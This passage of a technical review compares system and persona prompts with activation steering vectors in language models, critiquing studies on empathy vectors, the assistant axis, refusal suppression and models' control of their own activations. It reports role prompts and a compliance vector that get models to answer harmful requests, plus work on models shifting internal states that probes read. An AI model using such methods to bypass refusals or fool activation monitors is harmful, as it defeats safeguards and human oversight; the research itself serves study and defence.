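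Shorter prompts also got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and scores were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise in longer prompts, but that explanation can't be right as stated, because the score uses only the final token.

### Tracking the request and predicting the reply

The regression is evidence that the projection tracks the level of a trait that a prompt asks for, but not that it predicts how the model will behave, because the regression relates the projection to Claude Haiku's instructions and not to ratings of the chatbot's replies. A model's hidden states can reflect an instruction that the model doesn't follow. Toxicity may be an example, since its projection tracked the requested level closely, but a safety-trained model may well refuse to be toxic.

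In the user study in *Neural Transparency*, eighty participants wrote system prompts for emotional-support chatbots and estimated how strongly each trait would appear. Their estimates correlated with the projections (for empathy, $r = 0.68$) but were significantly higher or lower than the projections for eleven of fifteen trait labels. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. But the study didn't compare the estimates with what the chatbots wrote, so where the estimates and projections disagree, the participants may have been right. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) is better designed for checking projections against behavior because it separately records a judge's rating of the trait, the projection, and the model's actual choice, such as how much money it shares.

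### Empathy vectors from human replies

A test would have less built-in agreement if its vector were made without system prompts. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026) built such vectors in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, using replies that people had written to distressed strangers on Reddit. Annotators had labelled the replies for three components of empathy: acknowledging the other person's feelings, showing an understanding of their situation, and asking questions that invite them to say more. For each component, Ha and colleagues took the average hidden state for 100 replies with it and subtracted the average for 100 replies without it, in each of three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters.

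They then gave the models ten short persona prompts, such as "You are a cynical person" or "You are a psychotherapist", and compared the replies to 200 posts with replies from a plain "person" persona. An automatic classifier scored each reply from 0 to 2 on each component. The cynical persona lowered the score for acknowledging feelings by as much as 0.74, but no persona changed the hidden states' cosine with the corresponding vector by more than 0.055. Together, the three vectors captured only 2.6–3.1% of the squared length of the average persona shift at layer 15.

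Three random directions would capture less than 0.1%, so there is some real overlap. But steering with these vectors would barely reproduce the persona prompt's shift. Even the best combination of the three, at the best strength, would leave a relative error of about 0.98.

This result is compatible with the high $R^2$ values in *Neural Transparency*, because Karny and colleagues measured whether the projection orders prompts correctly, while Ha and colleagues measured how much of the shift lies along the vector. If each step up in requested empathy moved the state by one unit along the empathy vector and six units in a perpendicular direction, the projection would follow the requested level perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, but the vector would account for under 3% of the squared shift.

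A low share of the whole shift is also unsurprising for these personas, because telling a model that it is an engineer changes its vocabulary, examples and tone as well as its empathy. The 3% could still contain everything relevant to empathy. Ha and colleagues therefore compared persona prompts with direct steering. In Llama and Mistral, steering changed the score for acknowledging feelings and the projection onto the vector together, whereas persona prompts could change the score a lot with little change in the projection. This is better evidence than the low share that the prompts work by some means other than moving hidden states along the vector. The comparison was less useful in Qwen because steering itself barely changed the projection.

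Several features of the study make this poor match hard to interpret. Ha and colleagues took the vectors from the final token of each reply but averaged the persona shifts over all its tokens. Work on token positions by Ye and colleagues suggests that this difference alone could weaken the agreement. Each persona also wrote its own replies, so the shifts partly reflect differences in wording. Adding the vector for acknowledging feelings at normal strength raised the score by only 0.08–0.12. The score and the projection moved together most clearly for the cynical persona, which names an attitude, and less clearly for occupations and social groups. Testing an empathy vector made with the standard recipe on the same ten personas would show whether the prompts or the vectors cause the poor match.

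### Role prompts and the assistant axis

Role prompts cover a much wider range of behavior than single traits. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, such as consultant, gamer, ghost and hive. They had three chat models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answer 240 questions in each role. After a judge removed answers that didn't play the role, they averaged the hidden states over the answer tokens to get a vector for each role. Just 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance between roles.

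The first component was very similar in all three models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts lay at the other. The models' default answers were close to the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues defined an assistant axis as the average state for default answers minus the average of the role vectors. At the middle layer, this axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model. Much of the difference between role prompts is therefore how far they move the model from its usual character.

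This axis also comes from system prompts, but Lu and colleagues tested it on ordinary conversation. They had other language models play users who wanted coding help, writing help, emotional support, or a philosophical discussion about AI. The target models, which had no system prompt, stayed near the assistant end when coding and writing but drifted away in the emotional and philosophical conversations. A numerical summary of the user's latest message predicted the next reply's position on the axis with an $R^2$ of 0.53–0.77. So text that assigns no role can move a model along a direction extracted from role prompts. But the projection averages over the reply's tokens, so it may partly reflect the subject of the conversation.

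Lu and colleagues also have evidence that the projection predicts behaviour. They opened 2,750 conversations with a role prompt and an unrelated question, measured the projection of the first reply, and then made a harmful request. First replies further from the assistant end tended to be followed by more harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 across models, or 15–27% of the variance. The role itself explains some of the rest. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role leads to more harmful answers. A single projection can therefore indicate that the model has left its default character, but not which character it has taken on.

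Steering along the axis changes how models respond to role prompts. Models told to act as a lawyer or a debugger normally still describe themselves as an AI. When Lu and colleagues steered them away from the assistant end, the models more often took on the role entirely. Qwen 3 32B, for example, invented a birthplace and years of professional experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, theatrical prose, which the role prompts hadn't specified.

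The closest Lu and colleagues come to removing the direction while a prompt is in place is a method they call activation capping. At each of several layers, it replaces the state $h$ with

$$h - v\,\min(v^\top h - \tau,\, 0),$$

where $v$ is the assistant axis and $\tau$ a threshold. A state whose projection is below $\tau$ moves back up to $\tau$, and all others stay as they are. The test used role prompts designed to make models comply with harmful requests, which normally succeeded in 65–89% of cases. In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

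Much of the role prompts' harmful effect therefore depends on the model being away from the assistant end of the axis. But pushing a model back towards its default character could counteract a harmful prompt even if the prompt works mainly through other directions, so this does not show that 60% of the effect comes from movement along the axis.

### Public figures and other personas that steering reproduces badly

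If persona prompts and steering vectors work the same way, they should succeed and fail on roughly the same personas. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared them on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they built a vector from five positive and five negative prompts, combined with 20 questions, and added it at layer 15. To test prompting, they gave the model one line telling it who or what it was, followed by the question. A judge scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour.

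| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering matched prompting on the first two types and did much worse on the others. Bas and Novak argue that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. They suggest that a model steered towards Marie Curie might adopt her manner but would not mention her discovery of radium unless the context already contained it.

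A prompt that names Marie Curie stays in the context, so the model can use the name differently when answering a question about chemistry and one about Poland. Constant steering adds the same vector in both cases. However, the prompt contains little more than a name. The biographical facts are in the model's weights whether the researcher prompts or steers, and it is an open question why the model retrieves them when given the name but not when steered with the vector.

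Bas and Novak's own results also include failures that have little to do with knowledge. Steering made the model use double spacing but often did worse than prompting at making it write in capital letters, and neither requires biographical facts. Imitating a pirate mostly requires the right vocabulary, yet pirates belong to a category where steering lost more than 20 points.

A more mundane explanation is that steering damaged the answers. Across all behaviours, the average score for relevance to the question was 44 with steering and about 80 with prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. A convincing imitation of a public figure has to answer the question sensibly, but a judge can still rate a rambling reply as extraverted or neurotic. Constant steering may do this damage by pushing on every token, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt asking for sycophancy moves some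 answer tokens strongly and others hardly at all.

The extraction method may also suit these personas poorly. Extraversion has an opposite for the negative prompts to describe, but Marie Curie doesn't. Bas and Novak also steered only at layer 15, so another layer might work better. Their results show that constant steering at one layer can't replace a persona prompt, but not that missing knowledge is the reason. Asking a steered model simple biographical questions, at strengths that leave its answers coherent, would test that explanation more directly.

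### Refusal under a compliant persona

Some of the personas in these studies also make a model less likely to refuse. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) studied this link using a trait vector for compliance in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They derived the vector by comparing hidden states at the last token before the answer under system prompts that call for full, direct answers and prompts that call for evasion. Adding the vector at layer 20 reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. But only 42% of the steered Llama's responses counted as harmful. Another 56% were neither harmful nor refusals, and were typically incoherent or off-topic, according to Zhong and Li.

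They conclude that refusal depends on the model's persona. But this "persona" is close to refusal by construction, because one of the positive prompts tells the model not to replace answers with refusals, and one of the negative prompts tells it to refuse to share anything of substance. The difference between the positive and negative prompts would therefore very likely affect refusal.

The cosine between the compliance vector and a refusal direction extracted from harmful and harmless requests was surprisingly close to zero, at −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Withholding an answer because of an instruction and refusing because of a harmful request may therefore involve largely different directions.

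The small cosines don't support Zhong and Li's conclusion that the compliance vector does not simply cancel the refusal direction, because the effect also depends on the vector's length. They scaled the vector to three times a reference length, so it moved the state against the refusal direction by $3 \times 0.18 = 0.54$ reference lengths in Llama and by 0.84 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to suppress refusal depends on how far harmful requests normally move the state along the refusal direction. Steering with only the part of the compliance vector that is perpendicular to the refusal direction would show whether the vector can suppress refusal without this cancellation.

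Their main evidence comes from removing the compliance direction again after adding it:

| Intervention | Refusals, Llama (%) | Refusals, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Compliance vector added at layer 20 | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Same, direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Same, direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 67.1 |
| Same, direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 75.7 |
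| Same, direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Same, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 32.3 |

Zhong and Li interpret this pattern as evidence that persona blocks refusal at a late stage, after the model has computed that it should refuse. The rows for layers 18 and 20 cannot support that interpretation. At layer 18 there is nothing to remove because the vector has not been added yet, and removing it at layer 20, right after it is added, undoes the steering. The layer 22 result is more informative because it shows that the added component has most of its effect after that layer. But Zhong and Li chose to add the vector at layer 20, whereas a persona prompt acts through attention at every layer, so its effect on refusal could begin much earlier.

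They also added the refusal direction back. In Llama, this restored refusals to 42.8% at layer 22 but only to 2.6% at layer 14, which fits their account of a late block. The layer 14 responses are hard to interpret because one safety classifier rated 98% of them unsafe, while another judge found almost no harmful information in them.

None of these experiments measures refusal under a persona prompt. Zhong and Li used the compliant prompts only to extract the vector and gave the model a standard "helpful assistant" prompt in every test. The role prompts in *The Assistant Axis* raise compliance with harmful requests from under 5% to at least 65%, so persona prompts and persona vectors can change behaviour in the same way. They may do so along different directions, since the compliance vector's cosine similarity with an assistant axis was only 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Removing the compliance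 direction from a model under a compliant prompt would show whether the prompt's effect depends on that direction.

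## Telling a model to change its own activations

The refusal and persona studies mostly start with a prompt and test whether it moves the hidden state along a steering vector. In two other studies, researchers chose a direction first, then asked the model to move its hidden state along it. The direction doesn't come from the prompt being tested, so any match between them isn't built in, as it partly is between a trait vector and the prompts used to compute it. In both studies, the researchers can also hold the text of the reply fixed so that only the instruction changes.

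### Examples labelled by the model's own activations

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, based their experiments on neurofeedback, in which people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to raise or lower it. They tested seven chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used sentences from ETHICS, a dataset of first-person accounts of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

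They used 600 sentences to find the directions at each layer. One was the direction that best separates moral from immoral sentences, found by logistic regression. The others were seven principal components, ranging from the 1st to the 512th, most of which had no clear meaning. For another sentence with average hidden state $\bar h$, a direction $w$ then gives the label

$$y = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w^\top \bar h \ge \theta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

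where $\theta$ is the median projection, so about half the sentences get each label. The prompt lists up to 256 sentences with their labels, which it describes as scores of the activation of the model's "brain". It never explains what the scores measure. The last message asks the model to imitate label 0 or label 1.

In the explicit version of the task, the model writes a new sentence. In the implicit version, the researchers insert a random sentence from the dataset as the model's reply. Either way, they average the projection over the reply's tokens and compute Cohen's $d$,

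$$d = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_0}{s},$$

where $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_0$ are the mean projections when the prompt asks for label 1 and label 0, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. They also swapped the two labels in half of the runs, in case the digits themselves had an effect.

Activations shifted most along the moral direction, less along early principal components, and least along late ones. Dividing by $s$ corrects for the fact that early components vary more between sentences. The effect grew with the number of examples and was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. In the implicit version, it was much smaller throughout and close to zero in early layers. When the direction came from a middle layer, the shift built up over the preceding layers, levelled off, and then fell sharply at the last layer.

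The prompts were not very selective. Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target component by the average effect on all seven components they measured. This ratio was above 1 for the measured components from 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They infer that a model can control between 32 and 128 dimensions, but seven components are weak evidence for that estimate, and a ratio above 1 only means that the target moved more than average. They also found that prompts aimed at other directions usually moved an early component more than prompts aimed at the component itself. A steering vector, by contrast, moves the state only along the chosen direction at the layer where the researcher adds it.

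### Whether the reply's words carry the effect

The effect in the explicit version could arise simply because a model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 writes another kind sentence. Kind sentences project strongly onto the moral direction whatever the prompt says. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) calls this the trivial mechanism. The effect is much smaller with inserted sentences, which suggests that most of the explicit effect comes from the words the model writes.

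Aoki and colleagues point out, however, that even when the reply is inserted, the hidden states at its tokens may reflect the sentence the model would otherwise have written. This is a serious objection to the claim that models monitor and control their own activations, but it matters less for comparing prompts with steering vectors. If the prompt prepares the model to write something kind, and this moves the hidden state along the moral direction while the text stays the same, the prompt has still produced part of the shift that a steering vector would.

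Aoki and colleagues tested whether a model can find the direction without any clue from the text. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without saying how they computed it. The score depended on a probe, a classifier that estimates a property such as positive sentiment from the hidden state. In different conditions, the score rewarded high probe readings, rewarded low ones, or was random. In 45 of 120 tests, the final probe reading was significantly higher when the score rewarded high readings than when it rewarded low ones, but every effect was small ($d$ below 0.5).

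Even those 45 results overstate the evidence for control of hidden states. Half of the tests measured how the model itself classified the sentence, for example as positive or not, rather than the probe's reading. Sentiment accounted for 24 of the 45, and in those the text may have helped, because once a sentence reads as more than half positive, rewarding positivity also means showing the model higher scores, which may act as praise. In the middle layer, positivity rose over the 50 turns even with random scores, so comparing only the first and last turns would have been misleading.

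*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) compares the two designs. When models write freely, pattern matching explains at least part of the effect. With a fixed sentence, three of ten models still show small but significant control. Models therefore have little ability to find and follow a direction from scores alone, though they do much better when the prompt names the target.

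### Thinking about a word while copying a sentence

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether nine Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, could change their own activations when told to. To get a vector for "aquariums", he asked the model to talk about aquariums, took the hidden state just before the answer, and subtracted the average state for 100 other words. He made 50 such vectors. He then asked the model to write out an unrelated sentence and nothing else. In some prompts he told it to think about aquariums while writing, and in others he told it not to. He measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the hidden states at the sentence's tokens. For comparison, he repeated the measurement with vectors for words that the prompt didn't mention.

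In all nine models, the cosine was higher when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to, and higher than the cosine for unrelated words. The gap typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. In the Claude 3 models, the word's representation was still above baseline at the final layer, which Lindsey interprets as an impulse to say the word. In Opus 4.1, it had returned to baseline by that layer.

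The effect is not specific to Claude. A forum post, *intentional control of internal states in gemma 3 27b*, describes a replication in that model. The effect was also visible with two other ways of reading hidden states, one of which translates them into text. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the test in 25 open-weight models with 4 to 744 billion parameters, using ten concepts and 50 sentences. They added a baseline prompt that asks for the sentence and doesn't mention the concept. At each layer, they report

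$$d' = \frac{\bar r_{\text{instructed}} - \bar r_{\text{baseline}}}{\mathrm{SD}(r_{\text{baseline}})},$$

where $r$ is the average projection over a sentence's tokens and the standard deviation is taken across the 50 baseline sentences. They average $d'$ over concepts and report the layer with the largest effect in the instructed direction.

| Model | Rise when told to think about the concept ($d'$) | Drop below baseline when told not to ($d'$) | Agreement with requested intensity ($\rho$) |
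|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.81 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 3-Coder 480B | 10.93 | −0.35 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.55 | −0.03 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.12 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.08 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.55 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between the requested intensity and the projection, for prompts that ask the model to think about the concept at an intensity of 1, 2, 3 or 4 out of 4.

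The values in the first column are relative to a very small spread, which makes them look enormous. Sentences that have nothing to do with bread probably differ little in their projection on the bread vector, so even a modest shift can amount to many standard deviations. The $d'$ values also don't show how much of the prompt's whole shift lies along the vector. That share was very small for the empathy vectors that Ha and colleagues tested.

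Kowalski and colleagues also found two differences from constant steering. First, the rise was strongest at punctuation and determiners such as "the", and weaker at content words. They suggest that the hidden states at content words have less room for anything besides copying the sentence. Second, no model could think about the concept only at a particular layer when asked to. An experimenter can add a vector at any layer, but these prompts moved the state mainly in the deeper half of the network.

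### What an instruction not to think about the word does

Telling a model not to think about a word gives a lower projection than telling it to think about the word, but Lindsey still found the word represented more strongly than unrelated words in most models. Kowalski and colleagues used a prompt that never mentions the word as a baseline, and found the projection close to baseline. The largest drop below baseline in any model was 1.45 standard deviations. In Qwen 3-Coder, the projection was at least 0.35 standard deviations above baseline at every layer they recorded.

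Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. Lindsey used cosines, and Kowalski and colleagues used projections, which also depend on the length of the hidden state. If the cosine rises by 10% and the length falls by 10%, the projection barely changes. When Gemma 3 27B was told not to think about the concept, the cosine in its later layers was above baseline, but the hidden states were shorter, so the projection was closer to baseline. Transformers normalise the length of a hidden state before most computations, so the cosine is probably the better guide to what later components receive. Measured by cosine, the instruction suppresses the concept less completely than it appears to from the projections.

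People told not to think of a white bear can end up thinking of it more. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tests for the same rebound by measuring how well a concept can be recovered from a model's hidden states. The concept was easiest to recover when the prompt only mentioned it, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and far harder when it was absent. The paper found no consistent rebound, although some individual attention heads responded more to suppression than to a plain mention. Telling a model to suppress a concept therefore seems to undo part of the effect of mentioning it.

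### Whether mentioning the word is enough

Mentioning a word can affect later hidden states through attention, but this can't explain the gap between Lindsey's two main prompts, since both contain the word. He also tested whether any pair of positive and negative statements about the word would produce the gap. Pairs such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums" gave a much smaller gap or none.

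In another pair of prompts, one promised the model a reward and the other threatened it with punishment if the *user* thought about the word while the model wrote. The gap between these two prompts was also weaker or absent. When the reward or punishment depended on the *model* thinking about the word, the result was very similar to that of a direct instruction. The hidden state therefore depends on what the prompt asks of the model, not just on whether the prompt mentions the word or promises a reward.

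Lindsey's vectors still come from prompts that name the word, and the prompts he tests name it too. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reduces this overlap by using a model that also accepts images. The model was told to write a fixed sentence about a picture and either to imagine another object or not to think about it. Its activations aligned more closely with the object's text-derived direction under the "imagine" instruction for 95–99% of concepts at layers 37–61. For visual concept directions, the figure was 85–93% at layers 37–53. Alignment with unrelated concepts showed no consistent difference between the two instructions.

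It is less clear that the shift amounts to thinking about the word. A forum commenter, agastya, objects that the bread direction may also encode that bread is relevant to the user's instruction. A model has to represent its instructions to follow them, so the projection could rise for that reason alone. Lindsey also suggests a modest mechanism, in which the instruction marks the word as important and attention heads then retrieve more information from it, much as they would if the model had to write about aquariums.

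Lindsey also used the same vectors for steering. He added one to the hidden states at the tokens of a sentence in the prompt and asked the model which word it was thinking about. All nine models named the injected word or a related one at rates well above chance, and they could still copy the sentence when asked. Prompts can therefore move a hidden state along a vector that also works as a steering vector. But Lindsey didn't compare the sizes of the shifts from prompting and steering or measure how much they differ in other directions.

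The copying task also can't show whether movement along the vector causes any behaviour, because the model writes the same sentence under both instructions. To test this, an experimenter could remove the vector's direction from the hidden states at the copied sentence, then ask the model for the word. The model might still name the word by reading it from the prompt, so the experimenter would also have to stop it from attending to the original instruction.

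## Steering vectors extracted with different prompt formats

Lindsey kept the steering vector fixed and changed the prompt, as did Kowalski and colleagues. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) instead extracted several steering vectors for the same behaviour, changing only the prompt format. If those vectors point in different directions, no prompt could match the directions of all of them. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers the same experiment in more detail.

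### One question in seven formats

Braun and colleagues used 36 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each set tests for one behaviour, such as seeking power, being interested in science or preferring immediate rewards. One question in the immediate-rewards set asks the model to choose between (A) waiting a week for 100 dollars and (B) taking 10 dollars now. B is the answer that matches the behaviour.

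To extract a vector, they ran Llama 2 7B Chat on a positive and a negative version of each question and subtracted one hidden state from the other at layer 13 of 32. The versions depended on the format:

| Format | Positive version | Negative version | Token measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled | Question, then "B" | Question, then "A" | The answer letter |
| Instruction | Instruction to favour immediate rewards, then question | Instruction to favour larger, later rewards, then question | Last token before the answer |
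| Examples | Five questions with impatient answers, then question | Five questions with patient answers, then question | Last token before the answer |
| Instruction and examples | Both of the positive additions, then question | Both of the negative additions, then question | Last token before the answer |
| Prefilled, with instruction | As for "Instruction", then "B" | As for "Instruction", then "A" | The answer letter |
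| Prefilled, with examples | As for "Examples", then "B" | As for "Examples", then "A" | The answer letter |
| Prefilled, with both | As for "Instruction and examples", then "B" | As for "Instruction and examples", then "A" | The answer letter |

In the instruction format, both versions have the same question and final token, so the steering vector is the average shift in hidden states caused by replacing one instruction with its opposite. The plain prefilled format contains no instruction, and its two versions differ only in a single answer token. Comparing the vectors from these two formats therefore shows how a prompt's shift relates to a steering vector made without that prompt.

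For each behaviour and prompt format, Braun and colleagues extracted a steering vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. The test questions all used the same format, with no instruction, examples or filled-in answer.

### How closely the vectors agree

Seven formats give 21 pairs of vectors for each behaviour. The cosines below appear to be averages over the 36 behaviours, so the values for individual behaviours may vary more. The last column uses the formula for relative error to give the smallest error possible when one vector is rescaled to approximate the other.

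| Formats compared | Pairs | Cosine | Lowest relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilled with an instruction, examples or both | 3 | 0.61–0.86 | 0.51–0.79 |
| All prefilled formats | 6 | 0.25–0.86 | 0.51–0.97 |
| Formats without a prefilled answer | 3 | 0.32–0.44 | 0.90–0.95 |
| All formats | 21 | 0.07–0.86 | 0.51–0.998 |

The choice of questions can't explain the low values. When Braun and colleagues drew 200 or more questions at random and extracted the vector again in the same format, the cosine between the old and new vectors was above 0.99.

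The lowest cosine, 0.07, must come from pairing a prefilled format with one that isn't prefilled, since no pair within either group has a cosine that low. Braun and colleagues explain this by what the model predicts at the measured token. When the answer isn't prefilled, the model predicts the answer letter; otherwise it predicts whatever follows the letter, probably a closing bracket. These tasks require different computations, so the hidden states differ in different ways.

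Differences in token position plausibly explain only part of the disagreement between the vectors. Ye and colleagues did find that token positions carry different information, but the three formats without a prefilled answer all use the same position, and their cosines still don't exceed 0.44. Adding five examples to an instruction changes the vector a great deal, even though the requested behaviour and the kind of answer the model is about to produce stay the same.

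### Effects on the model's answers

To measure steering, Braun and colleagues used logits, the scores that a model gives each possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. With $y^+$ as the answer that matches the behaviour and $y^-$ as the other one, they computed

$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y^+) - \mathrm{logit}(y^-)$$

with and without steering. The effect of a vector on a question is the change in $m$.

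Averaged over all behaviours, the vectors from every format raised $m$, and no format was consistently best. But the vectors from each format also moved between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way. For individual behaviours, this share ranged from 3% to 50%. For the six behaviours that were easiest to steer, the mean effect ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 across formats, multiplying the odds of the matching answer by about 8 to 23. For the six hardest, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and some formats had a negative mean effect.

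The effect of steering depends more on the behaviour than on the prompt format. For many pairs of formats, the effects correlated above 0.8 across behaviours. Braun's thesis also cites Tan and colleagues (2024), who found that behaviours that are hard to steer in Llama 2 tend to be hard to steer in a Qwen model too.

The agreement is much weaker for individual questions. For some pairs of formats, the vectors' effects had little correlation across questions. The effects of the vector from five examples were negatively correlated with those of many other vectors, so it tended to work on questions where they failed. Random sampling can't have caused this, because Braun computed the effects directly from the logits. So two vectors can have the same average effect without changing the model in the same way.

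Braun's comparison of formats gives an advantage to those that produce longer vectors, because he added each vector at its own length. He points out that the format of the test questions may also favour the plain prefilled vectors.

### How distant vectors can have similar average effects

The simplest explanation is a shared component. Suppose two vectors of equal length are $v_1 = g + r_1$ and $v_2 = g + r_2$, where $g$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are perpendicular to each other. Their cosine is then

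$$c = \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|v_1\|\,\|v_2\|}.$$

The shared component $g$ is half as long as either vector when their cosine is 0.25, and about a quarter as long when it is 0.07. If only $g$ affects the behaviour, the two vectors steer equally well, and the rest of each vector reflects its prompt format.

Different directions can also lead to the same output without sharing anything. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a small steering step changes the logits $o$ almost linearly:

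$$o(h + \alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha J v,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the hidden state. If $J v_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Since $v_0$ can have any length, the two vectors can be far apart in angle.

The algebra is correct, but the matrix $J$ depends on the prompt, so $v_0$ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt on which the vectors agree. The experiments don't show that such directions exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to the steering vector barely changed the trait scores, with an average Cohen's $d$ of 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. But the added vector would be trivially small if the steering vector is much longer than 1. In another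 test, they gave the two vectors the same length and measured the logits. The perpendicular vector then moved the logits 54–84% as much as steering did in Llama, and 85–105% as much in Qwen. The outputs were clearly different, though the classifiers that scored the traits might not detect the difference.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared difference-in-means vectors with vectors from principal component analysis. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores under the two vectors differed by at most 0.25 in Cohen's $d$. This result is harder to dismiss, although the scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect. Comparing the scores under each vector with the scores without steering would show whether either had a substantial effect.

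*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) provides a clearer example, using vectors that make a model treat a codename as a known concept, such as "City 12345" as London. One such vector is the average hidden state for "London" minus the average for the codename, and it works well in early layers. But vectors found by training had very low cosine similarity with it, and vectors trained from different random starts also had low cosine similarity with each other.

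A shared component can't fully explain the results for the seven formats, and neither can differences in directions that don't affect the answer. If two vectors differed only in such directions, they would raise and lower $m$ on the same questions, but they often don't. A shared component could still produce the average effect, while the parts specific to each format help on some questions and hurt on others. One could test this by steering with only the component that all seven vectors share, and then with what remains of each vector after removing it.

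Braun's thesis favours a different explanation, in which the model doesn't represent the behaviour along a single direction. For instance, taking money now and skipping a medical check-up might both count as short-sighted, but the model's hidden states may move in a different direction for each choice. Each prompt format would then give a different linear approximation of a nonlinear representation. This would explain why adding the same vector for every question moves the model's answers to some questions the wrong way.

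The evidence on whether hard-to-steer behaviours have a linear direction is indirect. Braun trained a logistic regression to separate the hidden states for matching and non-matching answers, and it separated them with little overlap even for these behaviours. This result doesn't help decide whether they have a linear direction different from the steering vector, because he measured the separation on the 1,000 states used for training. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

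### Agreement among examples and reliable steering

The activation differences for single questions can vary in direction as much as the steering vectors from different prompt formats do. Braun and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector in the plain prefilled format. Behaviours with a higher average had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering moved the model the wrong way.

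The lengths of the vectors give an idea of the size of these cosines. Let $\Delta_i$ be the activation difference for question $i$, $c_i$ its cosine with the steering vector $v$, and $N$ the number of questions. Because $v$ is the mean of the differences,

$$\|v\|^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i v^\top \Delta_i = \frac{\|v\|}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|\,c_i, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|v\| = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\|\,c_i.$$

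If the differences all have about the same length, their average cosine with $v$ is roughly the length of $v$ divided by that length. In Braun's data, a typical difference was about twice as long as $v$ for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. The average cosine is therefore about 0.5 for the easiest behaviours and below 0.25 for the hardest.

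A related measure also predicted steering success. Braun and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the steering vector and compared the distance between the two groups of answers with the spread within each group. The groups were clearly separate for behaviours that are easy to steer but overlapped for the others, where a shift large enough to move one state into the other group is too small for another.

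Raising the agreement between activation differences doesn't always improve steering. With an instruction or examples in the prompt, the differences agreed much more closely. In the formats with an instruction and no prefilled answer, vectors from only ten questions usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, but they didn't steer more reliably. A likely reason is that every question in a set came with the same pair of opposed instructions. Each difference would then include the effect of swapping those two texts, even the parts of their wording unrelated to the behaviour, and this shared effect would make the differences more alike.

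High agreement is therefore a useful sign when comparing behaviours within one format, but a poor one when comparing formats. Even within one format, the evidence is only a correlation, found in one model on multiple-choice questions.

### What counts as a high cosine between a prompt and a vector

Two of Braun and colleagues' steering vectors for the same behaviour, extracted with different prompt formats but measured at the same token and layer, can have a cosine of only 0.32. If the shift caused by a system prompt had a cosine of 0.3 with a steering vector for the same trait, it would therefore match that vector nearly as well as another steering vector can. The low cosine would be no reason to think that the prompt works differently from the vector.

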